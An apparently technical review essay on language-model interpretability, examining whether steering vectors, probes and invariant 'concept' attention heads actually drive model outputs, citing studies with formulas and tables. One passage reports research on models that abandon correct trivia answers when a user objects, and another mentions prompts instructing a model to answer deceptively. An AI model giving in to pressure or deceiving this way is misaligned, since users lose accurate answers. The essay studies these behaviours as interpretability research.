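A feature that represents an operation should affect the logits differently in different contexts. For example, a feature that means "give the opposite" should promote "cold" after "hot" and "froid" in the French version of the prompt. When Anthropic's researchers inserted synonym features into prompts in three languages, the model answered with a different word in each, as predicted. Consistency therefore has to be judged by whether an intervention does what the concept predicts in each context.

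### Features for input and features for output

Hoang and colleagues also discuss the distinction Arad, Mueller and Belinkov drew in 2025 between input features, which mainly capture patterns in the text the model receives, and output features, which have an effect on its output that people can understand. An invariance test is well suited to finding input features, because it records when a feature is active. The test may miss a feature like the "John" neuron, whose effect is easier to describe than the texts that activate it.

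To steer a model, researchers can instead select features by their estimated effect. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, did this by adding a probe for the target concept at the model's last layer. If $\Pi$ is the probe's score and $f_i$ is a feature's activity, the estimate is

$$\frac{\partial \Pi}{\partial f_i} \cdot f_i$$

The derivative gives the change in the score per unit of activity, so multiplying it by the feature's activity approximates how much removing the feature would change the score. A feature that is very active but has no effect on the score gets an estimate of zero. However, the estimate only covers the effect on a probe's score, and a feature that changes that score may not change the text in the same way.

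Mueller and colleagues tested whether steering one concept disturbs others in Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. They generated sentences with known values for four concepts (voice, tense, sentiment and subject area). Most SAE features responded to no more than one concept, although predicting a concept well took at least ten features. From these responses, one would expect steering a feature to change only its own concept.

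Steering a feature generally affected several concepts, even with SAEs trained on data in which the concepts were uncorrelated. So the fact that a feature responds to only one concept doesn't show that steering it will change only that concept. For example, a feature might respond only to the past tense, yet make the text more negative when a researcher strengthens it.

One possible cause is that the activation space has too few dimensions for every concept to have its own perpendicular direction. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) points out that three concepts can vary independently even in a two-dimensional space, which cannot contain three perpendicular directions. If their directions are 120 degrees apart, moving an activation one unit along one direction moves it half a unit backward along each of the others. But this is probably not the whole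 explanation, because Mueller and colleagues found that the features affected separate subspaces. Later layers may also combine changes that start out separate.

Steering can also make a model less capable overall. The 2024 forum post *a sober look at steering vectors for llms* warns that steering vectors often degrade performance substantially, and that many studies don't measure this or underestimate it. It recommends running small versions of standard benchmarks while steering. Without such a check, a researcher might conclude that a vector suppresses a behavior when it has only made the model less capable.

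### When the effect depends on the prompt

Most steering vectors are the average difference in activation between paired examples with and without the target behavior.

Hoang and colleagues cite two studies as evidence that a steering vector's effect can vary with the input and the wording of the prompt, and can even be the opposite of what was intended. The earlier study, *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024), also examined whether vectors work on prompts unlike those used to build them.

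Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) later looked for ways to predict when steering would work, in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. Steering worked better when the activation differences from the training examples pointed in similar directions, and when the activations with and without the behavior were further apart. Braun and colleagues suggest that steering is unreliable when the model has no coherent direction for the behavior.

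The average of the differences represents each example better when the differences are similar. If all the differences have the same length and an average pairwise cosine of $c$, then with many examples each one has a cosine of about $\sqrt{c}$ with the average. This is 0.89 when $c = 0.8$ but only 0.32 when $c = 0.1$. Researchers can calculate $c$ before steering, and if they include several phrasings, a low $c$ suggests that the vector may not work on all of them.

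Even a coherent vector may represent something other than its label. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes two vectors built from the difference between correct and wrong answers, averaged over 80 pairs of questions. One vector came from questions where the model already favored the correct answer, and the other from questions where it favored the wrong one. The labels "correct" and "wrong" were accurate in both cases, but the vectors pointed in opposite directions in the projection the study examined. At least in that projection, they tracked which answer the model favored rather than which was correct. A researcher who used only questions the model could answer would have missed this reversal.

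A change of format can also separate two effects that seem to belong to one concept. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) applied the same steering vectors at the same strength while models answered a questionnaire about risk and performed a risk-taking task. They compared nine ways of building the vectors in four models. The directions that changed what the models reported about themselves were largely separate from those that changed what they did. This is a reason not to call a vector "risk-taking" after testing it only on a questionnaire, although switching from a questionnaire to a task is a much bigger change than a paraphrase, and people's answers about risk don't always match their behavior either.

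### Directions for reading and directions for steering

Researchers often train a probe for a concept and then steer with the probe's direction. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested whether the best direction for reading a concept is also the best for changing it. They compared directions of the form

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1} \Delta\mu$$

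Here $\Delta\mu$ is the difference between the average activations with and without the concept, and $\Sigma_W$ describes how activations vary among texts with the same label. When $\lambda$ is very large, $w_\lambda$ points along $\Delta\mu$. As $\lambda$ gets smaller, $w_\lambda$ increasingly compensates for variation unrelated to the label.

Such compensation helps a probe but not necessarily steering. Suppose one coordinate of an activation contains a mixture of sentiment and text length, while another contains only length. Let

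$$\Delta\mu = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma_W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.9 \\ 0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The best linear probe has the direction $(1, -0.9)$, because subtracting the second coordinate removes most of the influence of length. If the activations are normally distributed, this probe has an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.76 for the first coordinate alone. But steering along $(1, -0.9)$ also changes the length coordinate, which contains no information about sentiment. Steering along $(1, 0)$ avoids that side effect.

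Sadeghi and Becker found a similar pattern in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They adjusted the strength of each direction so that all had the same average effect on predictions for neutral sentences and none could appear better just by disrupting the model more. For both truthfulness and sentiment, the best steering direction in every model was closer to $\Delta\mu$ than the best probe was. When they repeated the comparison at ten depths in each model, the same was true in 59 of 60 cases.

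The exact optimum was less stable. For sentiment, an intermediate direction steered 27% to 56% more strongly than $\Delta\mu$, but this advantage shrank or disappeared when probing and steering used the same kind of text. Sadeghi and Becker calculated their directions from a formula, so trained probes may behave somewhat differently.

They also transferred directions between models, using a linear map fitted on neutral text. Probes kept 81% to 91% of their above-chance performance. In 11 of the 12 pairs of models, the mean-difference direction kept a smaller share of its steering effect than the probe kept of its performance, though nine of the pairs were inconclusive by the criteria set in advance. If this tendency holds up, the ability to detect a concept can transfer between models better than the ability to steer it.

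A failure to steer with a probe is therefore weak evidence that the model does not use the concept. The model may use the concept even if the probe's direction is a poor way to change it. The same caution applies to the concept vectors of Opiełka and colleagues, who selected them for invariance rather than effect.

### What makes a direction able to act

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, explain why a direction can work in one context and fail in another. They measure a concept by the total probability of the tokens that express it, such as "cannot" for refusal. Let $r$ be 1 for those tokens and 0 for all others, let $p$ be the model's next-token probabilities, and let $J$ describe how a small change in the activation changes the logits. Adding a small vector $v$ then changes the concept's probability by approximately

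$$\mathrm{Cov}_p(r, Jv) = \underbrace{\sigma_p(Jv)}_{\text{capacity}} \times \underbrace{\sigma_p(r)}_{\text{responsiveness}} \times \underbrace{\mathrm{Corr}_p(r, Jv)}_{\text{alignment}}$$

The covariance, standard deviations and correlation are computed over the whole vocabulary, with each token weighted by its probability. The effect is a covariance because probabilities must add up to 1. Raising every logit equally would leave the probabilities unchanged, so a push makes the concept's tokens more likely only if it raises their logits by more than the average.

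A direction's capacity is how strongly it affects the output. Shafran and Geva found that the sensitivity of later layers was concentrated in the equivalent of about 23 to 47 directions, depending on the model (around 1% of the residual stream's dimensions). Most directions therefore have little effect in a given context, including some that a probe can read accurately.

Responsiveness is $\sqrt{q(1-q)}$, where $q$ is the total probability the concept's tokens already have. This is 0.5 when $q$ is one half and 0.01 when $q$ is one in ten thousand, so with the other two factors unchanged, the same push has 50 times the effect in the first case. In Shafran and Geva's experiments, as long as the text stayed fluent, about 94.5% of the added probability went to the 2.5% of tokens that were already most likely.

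This can make a feature look tied to one format when it is not. In the open-ended prompt for the opposite of "hot", "cold" is a likely next token, but in the quiz the next token should be a letter. Steering toward "cold" may therefore have almost no effect on the quiz output, even if the model uses the same internal state for opposites in both formats. A fair test would measure the effect on the letter that labels "cold".

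Alignment is how well the push favors the concept's tokens over others. In the prompt "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is", Shafran and Geva pushed the activation toward "green" at different positions. The last position had more than three times the capacity of earlier ones, but its alignment was only 0.14, compared with 0.88 at the word "green". The push at "green" had a 3.2 times larger estimated effect on the answer, even though it was seven positions earlier.

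A further test covered 50 concepts on 16,000 web texts in four models. Compared with cases where capacity, responsiveness and alignment were all high, low capacity reduced the effect of steering by 84% and low responsiveness reduced it by 95%. When alignment was low, steering toward a concept could make its tokens less likely.

The best direction for a concept also changed with the context. In most of the models, a concept's best directions in different texts had an average cosine similarity below 0.2. Transferring the best direction from one text to another preserved at most 40% of its alignment. This seems to count against each concept having a single direction, but the method finds the direction that raises the chosen tokens most in a particular text. That direction may be a shortcut specific to the text, and another direction could work moderately well in every text without being the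 best in any.

Limiting probes to high-capacity directions made them better for steering. The median improvement ranged from 17% in Llama to 118% in Gemma, while median concept-detection accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. So ordinary probes give a lot of weight to directions that have little effect on later layers.

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) describes a similar obstacle. A concept can be present at a layer even though the difference between average activations does not point toward the right output tokens. Steering along that difference then has weak or unpredictable effects, so a failure to steer at one layer does not show that the concept is absent.

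### What a successful steer proves

A vector that reliably makes a model's text more negative may not be the model's concept of negative sentiment. One reason is that many different vectors can have the same effect. Suppose the effect comes entirely from a direction $u$, with length 1. One researcher finds $v_1 = u + n_1$ and another finds $v_2 = u + n_2$, where $n_1$ and $n_2$ have no effect on later layers. If $n_1$ and $n_2$ each have length 3 and are perpendicular to $u$ and to each other, the cosine between $v_1$ and $v_2$ is only 0.1. Both vectors steer equally well, even though most of each vector's length comes from a part that doesn't contribute to the effect.

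In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla tested whether steering vectors contain the concepts they are supposed to represent. For 950 concepts and four steering methods in an instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B, Shukla decomposed each vector into SAE features and checked whether the concept's feature was among the top 20. It was in at most 0.4% of cases, not significantly more often than chance. This is evidence that a steering vector can lack the concept it is named for, but the result may instead be due to the SAE. If the SAE splits a concept into many narrow features, there may be no single matching feature to find.

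Hewitt's results are a more direct challenge. He trained vectors by gradient descent to produce the desired responses while limiting other changes to the output. One of these vectors steers toward four different tasks at four different strengths, which contradicts the idea that adding more of a direction expresses the same concept more strongly. One of the tasks was writing text with negative sentiment, and anyone who had tried only the strength for that task would have reported a sentiment direction. In his other experiment, adding two vectors produces a third, unrelated behavior, which contradicts the idea that adding two directions expresses both concepts. Successful steering therefore shows that a particular change to the activation is enough to cause a behavior under the tested conditions, but not that the model represents the concept along that direction.

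A defender of linear features could object that Hewitt's vectors are artificial. Gradient descent could adjust thousands of numbers to satisfy four tasks, so it may have found activations that the model never produces on its own. Hewitt anticipates this objection. He sees no reason to consider average differences or SAE directions more natural, especially since vectors trained by gradient descent steer better while preserving quality, and he asks anyone who relies on naturalness to define it.

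A partial definition seems possible if researchers measure how far activations from ordinary text extend along $v$. If ordinary negative texts cluster around $\alpha_1$ and texts typical of another task cluster around $\alpha_2$, the model uses different distances along one direction for different things, and the objection fails. If ordinary activations never come near these strengths, the experiment is better evidence of how the later layers handle unfamiliar input than of how the model represents concepts. It would still be a reason for caution about steering, which often uses strengths outside the normal range.

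The defender can also make the weaker claim, which Hewitt grants, that some concepts are linear even if not all are. This is easier to defend, but researchers then have to demonstrate linearity for each concept instead of assuming it. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) cites a result by Bigelow and colleagues that suggests a test. If a concept's representation is linear, the concept's log-probability rises linearly with steering strength. Testing several strengths takes little compute, and Hewitt's vector would fail because its effect changes from one task to another.

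## Invariant features that do not drive the output

Researchers seldom check whether the features that pass an invariance test also produce the answer. Opiełka and colleagues compared the two in the same models, on the same prompts. They picked one set of attention heads for their effect on the answer and another for giving similar outputs across formats. If the invariance criterion is right, the two sets should contain mostly the same heads.

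### Two ways of choosing attention heads

The seven relations in the study are opposites, synonyms, categories ("apple" to "fruit"), cause and effect, translation, present to past tense, and singular to plural. Each relation appears in open-ended English, in open-ended French or Spanish, and as an English quiz, with 50 prompts per combination. The models are Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 (7 and 72 billion).

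The researchers measured a head's effect by patching its average output on clean prompts into prompts with scrambled word pairs, then averaging the rise in the probability of the right answer over all relations and formats. They measured its invariance with representational similarity analysis, which checked how well its outputs grouped by relation. The summed outputs of the few heads with the largest effects form a function vector, and those of the few most invariant heads form a concept vector.

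The two lists had no head in common among their top five in any model. The table shows the overlap for longer lists, next to the number of heads that two random lists of the same length would share on average.

| Model | Shared in top 20 | Expected by chance | Shared in top 100 | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 0.4 | 28 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0 | 0.1 | 6 | 2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 4 | 0.5 | 39 | 13 |
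| Qwen 2.5 72B | 1 | 0.1 | 13 | 2 |

The longer lists overlap about three to seven times as much as random ones would, so a head's invariance and its effect are somewhat related. But most heads have an effect close to zero, and many of the top 100 probably do very little. The steering vectors contain at most five heads each, and none of those heads is on both lists.

Patching within one format might favor heads specific to that format, so Opiełka and colleagues also patched between formats in Llama 70B, in all six directions. In each direction, the five heads with the largest effects included at least one of the five original function heads, and usually three or four, but none of the top five concept heads. The evidence is good for patches into open-ended prompts, where the best head raised the probability of the right answer by 0.12 to 0.41. For patches into the quiz, the best head raised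 it by only 0.01 or 0.02, so that ranking may be mostly noise.

Patching one head at a time would miss heads that have an effect only in combination. It also cannot show whether the model needs the concept heads. To test that, researchers would have to remove the heads and check whether the model still gives the right opposite.

### How format-bound are the function vectors?

In Llama 70B, function vectors from the same format had an average cosine similarity of 0.90, even across different relations. Function vectors for the same relation were nearly perpendicular between the open-ended prompts and the quiz. Concept vectors grouped by relation instead, but the format still had some effect on them, with an average cosine similarity of 0.55 within a format.

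Opiełka and colleagues conclude that function vectors represent something like "antonym in multiple-choice format". They argue that if the vectors contained a shared representation of the relation, cosine similarity should reveal it. This doesn't follow, because a large format component can hide a smaller shared one. Suppose that every function vector is the sum of a format part with length 3 and a relation part with length 1, and that all these parts are perpendicular to one another. Two relations in the same format then have a cosine of

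$$\frac{3^2}{3^2 + 1^2} = 0.9$$

and one relation in two formats has a cosine of

$$\frac{1^2}{3^2 + 1^2} = 0.1$$

These figures match the reported pattern, even though the relation part here is identical in both formats. Subtracting each format's average vector before comparing the vectors would show whether real function vectors also have a relation part that is the same across formats.

Patching between formats suggests that the function heads may be less tied to one format than their cosines imply. A single head's average output on quiz prompts, when patched into open-ended English prompts, raised the probability of the right answer by 0.23, so that head must have carried something about the relation that was useful outside the quiz.

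Two further checks show that the quiz format strongly affects the function vectors. In the first, the quiz asked for the word instead of its letter. The function vectors still grouped by format, so the need to output a letter does not explain the separation. The second check used only the three heads that ranked in the top ten for all three formats. Even these heads' outputs for the same relation were nearly perpendicular between the quiz and the open-ended prompts, though the same objection about a hidden shared part applies.

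### Steering with each vector

For the steering test, Opiełka and colleagues built prompts that mix two tasks. Each prompt gives three English word pairs that illustrate a relation such as "opposite", then two pairs that translate English words into French, and then a new word. Without intervention, the model usually translates the new word. The researchers tried to make it apply the first relation instead by adding a function vector or a concept vector at the last token.

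For the word "salty", Llama 70B gave a probability of 49% to the first token of the French translation and 2% to "sweet". The table shows which tokens' probabilities rose the most, in percentage points, when the researchers added a vector for opposites.

| Source of the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended English | "sweet" +56 | "sweet" +49 |
| Open-ended French | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54 |
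| English quiz | opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35 |

"Su" and "dou" look like the beginnings of "sucré" and "doux", French words for "sweet". The French function vector therefore transferred the language as well as the relation, and the quiz function vector transferred part of the quiz layout. The concept vector promoted the English opposite in all three cases.

Function vectors taken from open-ended English, the format of the test prompts, had larger effects overall than concept vectors. Function vectors taken from another format, especially the quiz, often lost this advantage. With concept vectors, the model's next-token probabilities depended less on which format the vectors came from. This held in all four models, and the difference was greater for the quiz than for French.

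The quiz vector may have failed partly because the intervention was so strong. In Llama 70B, the researchers added the vectors at ten times their natural size. If a quiz function vector consists of a large format part and a small relation part, this would amplify both, and the format part could determine the output. Patching replaces a head's output with one of ordinary size, which may be why patching in quiz activations did help in open-ended prompts. Steering with the format part removed would test this explanation.

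When the prompt contained no examples of the relation, concept vectors had almost no effect. Opiełka and colleagues conclude that function vectors are needed to start a task, and that concept vectors can only strengthen a task the prompt has already introduced.

Some of this may have a simpler explanation, which is that the right answer is very unlikely without examples. If its probability is only one in ten thousand, then by Shafran and Geva's formula the same push would have, other things being equal, about a fourteenth of the effect it has on a token at 2%, like "sweet" in the mixed prompt. Function vectors can work despite this low probability, so the two kinds of vector do differ, but perhaps only in degree.

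### Why the concept vectors are not simply irrelevant

Adding a concept vector computed from quiz prompts made an English opposite much more likely in a prompt about translation. If later layers ignored the vector, adding it would have had no effect at any strength.

In a Spanish version of the experiment, the effect looks even more like that of a concept. The prompts mixed Spanish opposites with translations from Spanish into English. Concept vectors from English prompts steered the model toward the Spanish opposite, such as "muerto" (dead) for "vivo" (alive). The vector seems to supply the instruction to give the opposite, while the prompt determines the language. Function vectors from Spanish prompts, by contrast, promoted French translations almost as much as those from French prompts did, which suggests that they carry a general signal for a foreign language.

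Patching the concept vectors' attention heads into scrambled prompts did not restore the answer, and the vectors had almost no effect on prompts without examples. They did change the answer when two tasks competed, but only at 10 to 15 times their natural strength, depending on the model. This shows that later layers can respond to the concept vector, but not that they do so when the model answers an ordinary prompt.

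### Smaller changes of wording

Function vectors seem to transfer much better across changes of wording than to a quiz format. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) tested this with twelve tasks, six models and eight templates per task, such as "The opposite of {X} is" and "antonym({X}) =". Nadaf defines the vectors a little differently, as the average activation with worked examples minus the average without them.

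In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, vectors for opposites gave 73.8% accuracy on the template they came from and 74.4% on the other seven. For English-to-Spanish translation, accuracy fell from 83.3% to 65.6%, the largest drop in that model. Whether the two templates had the same style (natural, symbolic, question or formal) made no significant difference in any model.

These figures probably overstate how well the vectors generalize. Every template contained a word that named or described the task, such as "antonym" or "capital", so the prompt already specified the task. The tasks that were easy to steer also tended to be ones the model could do without steering. A vector that only encoded "answer with a single word, as in the examples" might therefore have transferred too. Swapping vectors between tasks would test this, because a vector specific to plurals should not help with opposites.

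Nadaf also found that the cosine between two vectors hardly predicts whether one will work on the other's template. Once the task is known, the cosine explains at most 1.1% more of the variance in accuracy. So two nearly perpendicular function vectors for the same relation may still have the same effect. The main evidence that function vectors are format-bound is their effect on the output, such as promoting the bracket.

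### Three cases that tested decodability

In several other studies, a probe could read information that had little effect on the output when altered. The three in the table tested decodability without systematically applying meaning-preserving rewrites, so they are only indirect evidence about invariance.

| Study | What was readable | How far the reading generalized | Result of the intervention |
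|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket sequences | Nesting depth, distance, innermost open bracket | To longer and deeper sequences, poorly for depth and distance | Only blocking access to the innermost open bracket ruined performance |
| Paper and realized outcomes | Whether a gain or loss is final | To new prompts, including some by another author | Steering left the median answer unchanged |
| Truth probe | Whether a statement is true | To statements held out from the analysis | The features most aligned with the probe had a weak effect |

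In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained two-layer transformers with one attention head per layer on sequences such as "([{}])". To predict a closing bracket, the model has to know which bracket was opened most recently and is still open. Blocking attention from a closing bracket to that open bracket lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, compared with 1 point for blocking attention to a random position.

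Depth is the number of brackets open at a given point, and distance is how far apart two brackets are in the tree of nested pairs. Removing the depth direction from the residual stream made no difference on the harder versions of the task. Removing a two-dimensional subspace for distance had no effect either, while removing two random dimensions lowered performance by 20 points. This seems to clearly separate the one variable the model uses from depth and distance, which it only represents.

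However, the probes read the residual stream after the last layer, when attention has already found the open bracket, so an edit there comes too late to affect the search. In the same study, removing the residual-stream direction for the innermost open bracket also did far less damage than blocking attention to that bracket, although the model clearly uses that variable. Removing probe-aligned directions from the vectors that determine where the head attends reduced attention to the right bracket by 0.78 to 0.89. Those edits removed at least 8 of only 64 dimensions, so part of the drop may be general damage. Still, they suggest that an apparently inert direction can contribute to the answer earlier in the computation. The distance probe was also weak, with a correlation of only 0.35 between predicted and true distances on ordinary test sequences.

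Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, studied the realization effect from behavioral economics. People tend to take more risk after a loss that is still on paper, such as a share that has dropped in price but has not been sold, and less after a loss they have realized. In Gemma 3 4B, a direction at layer 18 separated the two situations, ranking them correctly in 91% of the held-out pairs and 93% of 28 new pairs written by a different language model.

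They then added this direction while the model chose a bet between 1 and 1,000 Swiss francs and a risk level from 1 to 5. At all five strengths, the median change in both answers was zero. The average bet rose by 7 to 15 francs whether they pushed toward "realized" or toward "paper". How strongly the direction separated the two situations in a pair of matching prompts was also almost unrelated to how much the bets differed (correlation 0.07).

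Walsh and Barkett think the model tracks whether an outcome is final but chooses its numbers by other means. They argue that the push was not too weak, because even a weak push the opposite way should have produced a small reversal. But a push that is too weak would leave only noise in both directions, which is roughly what they found. In their own check, which asked the model directly whether an outcome was realized or on paper, a strong push raised the share of "realized" answers only from 14% to 20%. If the push barely changes that answer, its failure to change a bet is little evidence of what the bet depends on. This result is only rough, because the check used a slightly different direction and some prompts with duplicated instructions.

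In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) analyzed a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, using prompts that instruct the model to answer "True" or "False" deceptively. They ranked SAE features by how closely each feature's direction aligns with the probe, and separately by how sensitive the answer is to a small change in the feature. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings. The table shows how often the answer flipped when they removed different parts of the activation.

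| What they removed | Answers that flipped |
|---|---|
| The whole probe direction | 18.1% |
| 16 features chosen for alignment and activity | 17.6% |
| 16 features high in both rankings | 12.1% |
| 16 features most aligned with the probe | 6.1% |
| 16 features to which the answer is most sensitive | 5.4% |
| 16 random features | 0.8% |

Removing the probe direction changed nearly a fifth of the answers, so the direction does affect the output. But one direction can mix features that have a large effect with features that have a small one. Even the features most aligned with the probe flipped more answers than random ones. Ranking features by alignment performed badly partly because it doesn't account for whether a feature is active, and removing an inactive feature changes nothing. Researchers who find an invariant direction could make the same mistake if they interpret it by the SAE features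 most aligned with it.

A readable direction can also have an unexpected effect. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) examined a small model at a stage of training when it did worse than chance at choosing between names. One direction encoded whether a name had appeared before, and the researchers suspected that it caused the errors. Removing it made the model perform even worse, so the model was using the direction, but the direction was not causing the errors.

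A direction can also strongly affect the output without being easy to read. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, a 2026 study of models trained on images and text, describes such a direction in Qwen3-VL-8B. It distinguished two reasoning tasks only 54% of the time, compared with an average of 82.5% for random directions, so a search for the most readable direction would have missed it. Nadaf found 10 of 72 combinations of task and model in which steering worked even though applying the model's own output step early did not reveal the right answer at any intermediate layer. A nonlinear probe did find the answer in half of these. A vector that means "name the capital" can steer the model without containing the name of any capital.

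### Possible explanations

Several hypotheses could explain why a model has a state that represents a relation across formats but doesn't use it to answer. The available evidence fits them to different degrees, and each could be right about different features.

#### Detection and execution

Opiełka and colleagues suggest that concept heads might detect which relation the prompt is about, and function heads might then carry it out. This would explain why concept vectors help only when the prompt already contains the relation. To test it, researchers could replace the concept heads' outputs on a prompt about opposites with those from a prompt about plurals. The function heads' outputs and the answer should then both shift toward plurals. If the researchers hold the function heads at their original outputs, the effect on the answer should disappear.

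The patching results count somewhat against this explanation. Inserting a concept head's clean output into a scrambled prompt should have helped the function heads carry out the relation, but no concept head had a large effect. Perhaps the function heads need matching input from several heads. The two kinds of head also lie in similar layers, so at least some concept heads may come too late to influence the function heads.

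#### A backup circuit

Opiełka and colleagues also suggest that the concept heads might belong to a backup circuit that produces the answer only when the main one fails, a possibility that also makes ablation results hard to interpret. If so, removing only the concept heads should have little effect, but removing both the concept heads and the function heads should do much more damage than removing the function heads alone.

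Scrambled prompts already come close to this situation, because they give the function heads no consistent relation. A backup with the right information should have been able to take over, but it did not. This evidence is not decisive, because a backup might respond only when the function heads produce no output at all, and they still produce output on scrambled prompts.

#### A by-product

The heads might give similar outputs across formats because the prompts for a relation share something other than the relation itself. All the past-tense prompts consist of verbs and all the plural prompts consist of nouns, so a head that tracks only part of speech would score well on the similarity analysis without representing any relation. The English and French prompts may also use words with similar meanings, which could make the outputs similar whatever the relation between the words.

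Matching the vocabulary would test whether the heads track the relation or only the words. Opposites such as "rise" and "fall" are verbs, so researchers could compare them with past-tense pairs made from the same verbs. If the heads no longer separate the two relations, they were tracking the words. The steering results already make this unlikely as a full explanation for opposites, because a vector for "adjectives" would not be expected to favor "sweet" over all other adjectives after "salty". But a concept head could still be a by-product in another sense, because it might represent the relation correctly while no later layer uses its output at normal strength.

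#### Use elsewhere

These patching and steering tests all measured effects on the next answer. A model might use its representation of the relation for something else, such as explaining the answer a few sentences later or recognizing that the examples have changed. Similarly, a person can form plurals automatically and need the concept of a plural only to state the rule.

A simple test would be to ask the model, after the word pairs, what rule they illustrate. If patching concept heads from a prompt about plurals makes the model name plurals as the rule, while patching function heads does not, the concept heads have a use that the original experiment could not detect. The same goes for the realization effect, where the model might ignore the difference between paper and realized losses when it picks a number but rely on it when it explains what happened to the investor's money.

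#### A poorly estimated direction

A direction may fail to affect the output because it is only a rough estimate of the one the model uses. In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) studied models that give up a correct answer to a trivia question when the user objects. They used four types of objection, with five paraphrases of each. For each model, they estimated a direction from the difference between episodes in which the model gave in and those in which it held firm, then removed that direction at every layer.

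| Model | AUROC of the direction | Change in how often the model switched to a wrong answer | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.632 | −2.1 points | −5.9 to +2.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710 | +1.4 points | −2.0 to +4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778 | −4.8 points | −8.3 to −1.2 |

Only the most accurate of the three directions had a clear effect, reducing switches by about a quarter, from 17.8% to 13.0% of episodes. Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that how accurately a direction detects the behavior predicts whether it has a causal effect, but statistical significance does not, since even the weakest direction was significant.

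Three models are too few to establish this. They differ in more than the quality of the direction, and the interval for the smallest model includes an effect as large as the one in Qwen2.5-7B. A cleaner test would use one model and estimate the direction from increasing numbers of examples. If the direction's effect grows as the estimate becomes more accurate, the earlier failures were due to poor estimates.

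This explanation is plausible for weak probes, but it doesn't fit cases in which the reading was nearly perfect. It could still apply to the concept heads, because Opiełka and colleagues chose heads that distinguish all seven relations at once. They acknowledge that this may miss heads that represent only one relation. A separate search for each relation might find invariant heads with a larger effect on the answer.

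#### Readable before causal

Finally, a model might learn to represent a property early in training and only later learn to use it. Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, looked for such a delay in six Pythia models, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight training checkpoints. On four families of simple tasks, probes had an AUROC of at least 0.99 from the first checkpoint onward. Steering along the probe's direction had no significant effect in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint. Steering made the right answer less likely in four early combinations and more likely in one other.

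The data support "readable but not causal" much better than "readable before causal", because steering never worked reliably in any of the six models. If the models had only begun to use the features later, steering should have started to work by the end of training. Five of the 48 results were significant, which is not far above the two or so expected by chance.

The null results in the larger models may not mean much. In the three largest, measurement noise was at least about as large as the biggest effect found anywhere in the study. The probes' early success is also suspicious, because a property that a probe can read almost perfectly when the model can barely do the task may be a superficial feature of the prompt. Evidence for a delay would require a direction that has no effect at one training stage and a growing effect at later ones, in a model where the measurement is precise enough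 to detect it.

### Separate routes to the same answer

Whichever explanation is right for the concept heads, these results weaken step 4 of the argument for the invariance criterion. That step moves from the fact that a model answers alike across rewrites to the claim that its answer runs through whatever stays the same inside. A model could instead compute

$$y(x) = \begin{cases} a(x) & \text{if the prompt is open-ended} \\ b(x) & \text{if the prompt is a quiz} \end{cases}$$

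while another state $c(x)$ represents the relation identically in both formats and has no influence on $y$. The routines $a$ and $b$ agree because training rewarded the right answer in both kinds of text. Nothing inside the model has to connect them. Measuring $c$ more carefully, or on more rewrites, would only confirm that it is invariant.

No study has shown that a large model works in quite this way, but Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) found a partial separation in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* They gave models the same tasks through either worked examples or a written instruction such as "map a country to its capital city", and identified the 20 attention heads with the largest effect on the answer for each format. The two lists shared only 4 heads in Llama-3.1-8B and 7 in Llama-3.2-3B. Random lists would share fewer than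 one on average, so the two sets of heads overlap considerably more than chance but are mostly separate.

Davidson and colleagues also built a function vector from each set of heads. Adding both vectors usually improved accuracy more than adding either one, which could mean that each contained something the other lacked. But in some models, adding the same vector twice worked about as well as adding both, so some of the gain came from adding a larger vector overall. They note that they cannot rule out a common representation that their method failed to find.

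The function heads in Opiełka and colleagues' study are also partly shared across formats. Three ranked in the top ten for all three, and activations from one format often helped in another. Step 4 therefore does not always hold, but answers in two formats may still depend on some of the same components. If they do, the evidence so far suggests these are the function heads, which a search for the most invariant heads would have missed.

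The size of the rewrite seems to matter too. Nadaf's vectors kept most of their effect when only the template changed, while a quiz or a written instruction engaged partly different heads. If this pattern is general, step 4 is safest for light paraphrases, but these are also the weakest evidence that a feature represents the concept. A change of format is a stricter test, but it is more likely to make the model reach its answer by another route.

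## What would show that a model uses a concept

Opiełka and colleagues looked for attention heads in two ways, by invariance and by effect on the answer, and got different lists. Which list contains the model's real concept of "opposite" depends partly on what "real concept" means. Researchers use the phrase to mean a state that carries information about the relation, the state that produces the answer, or whatever explains why the model still succeeds when the phrasing is new.

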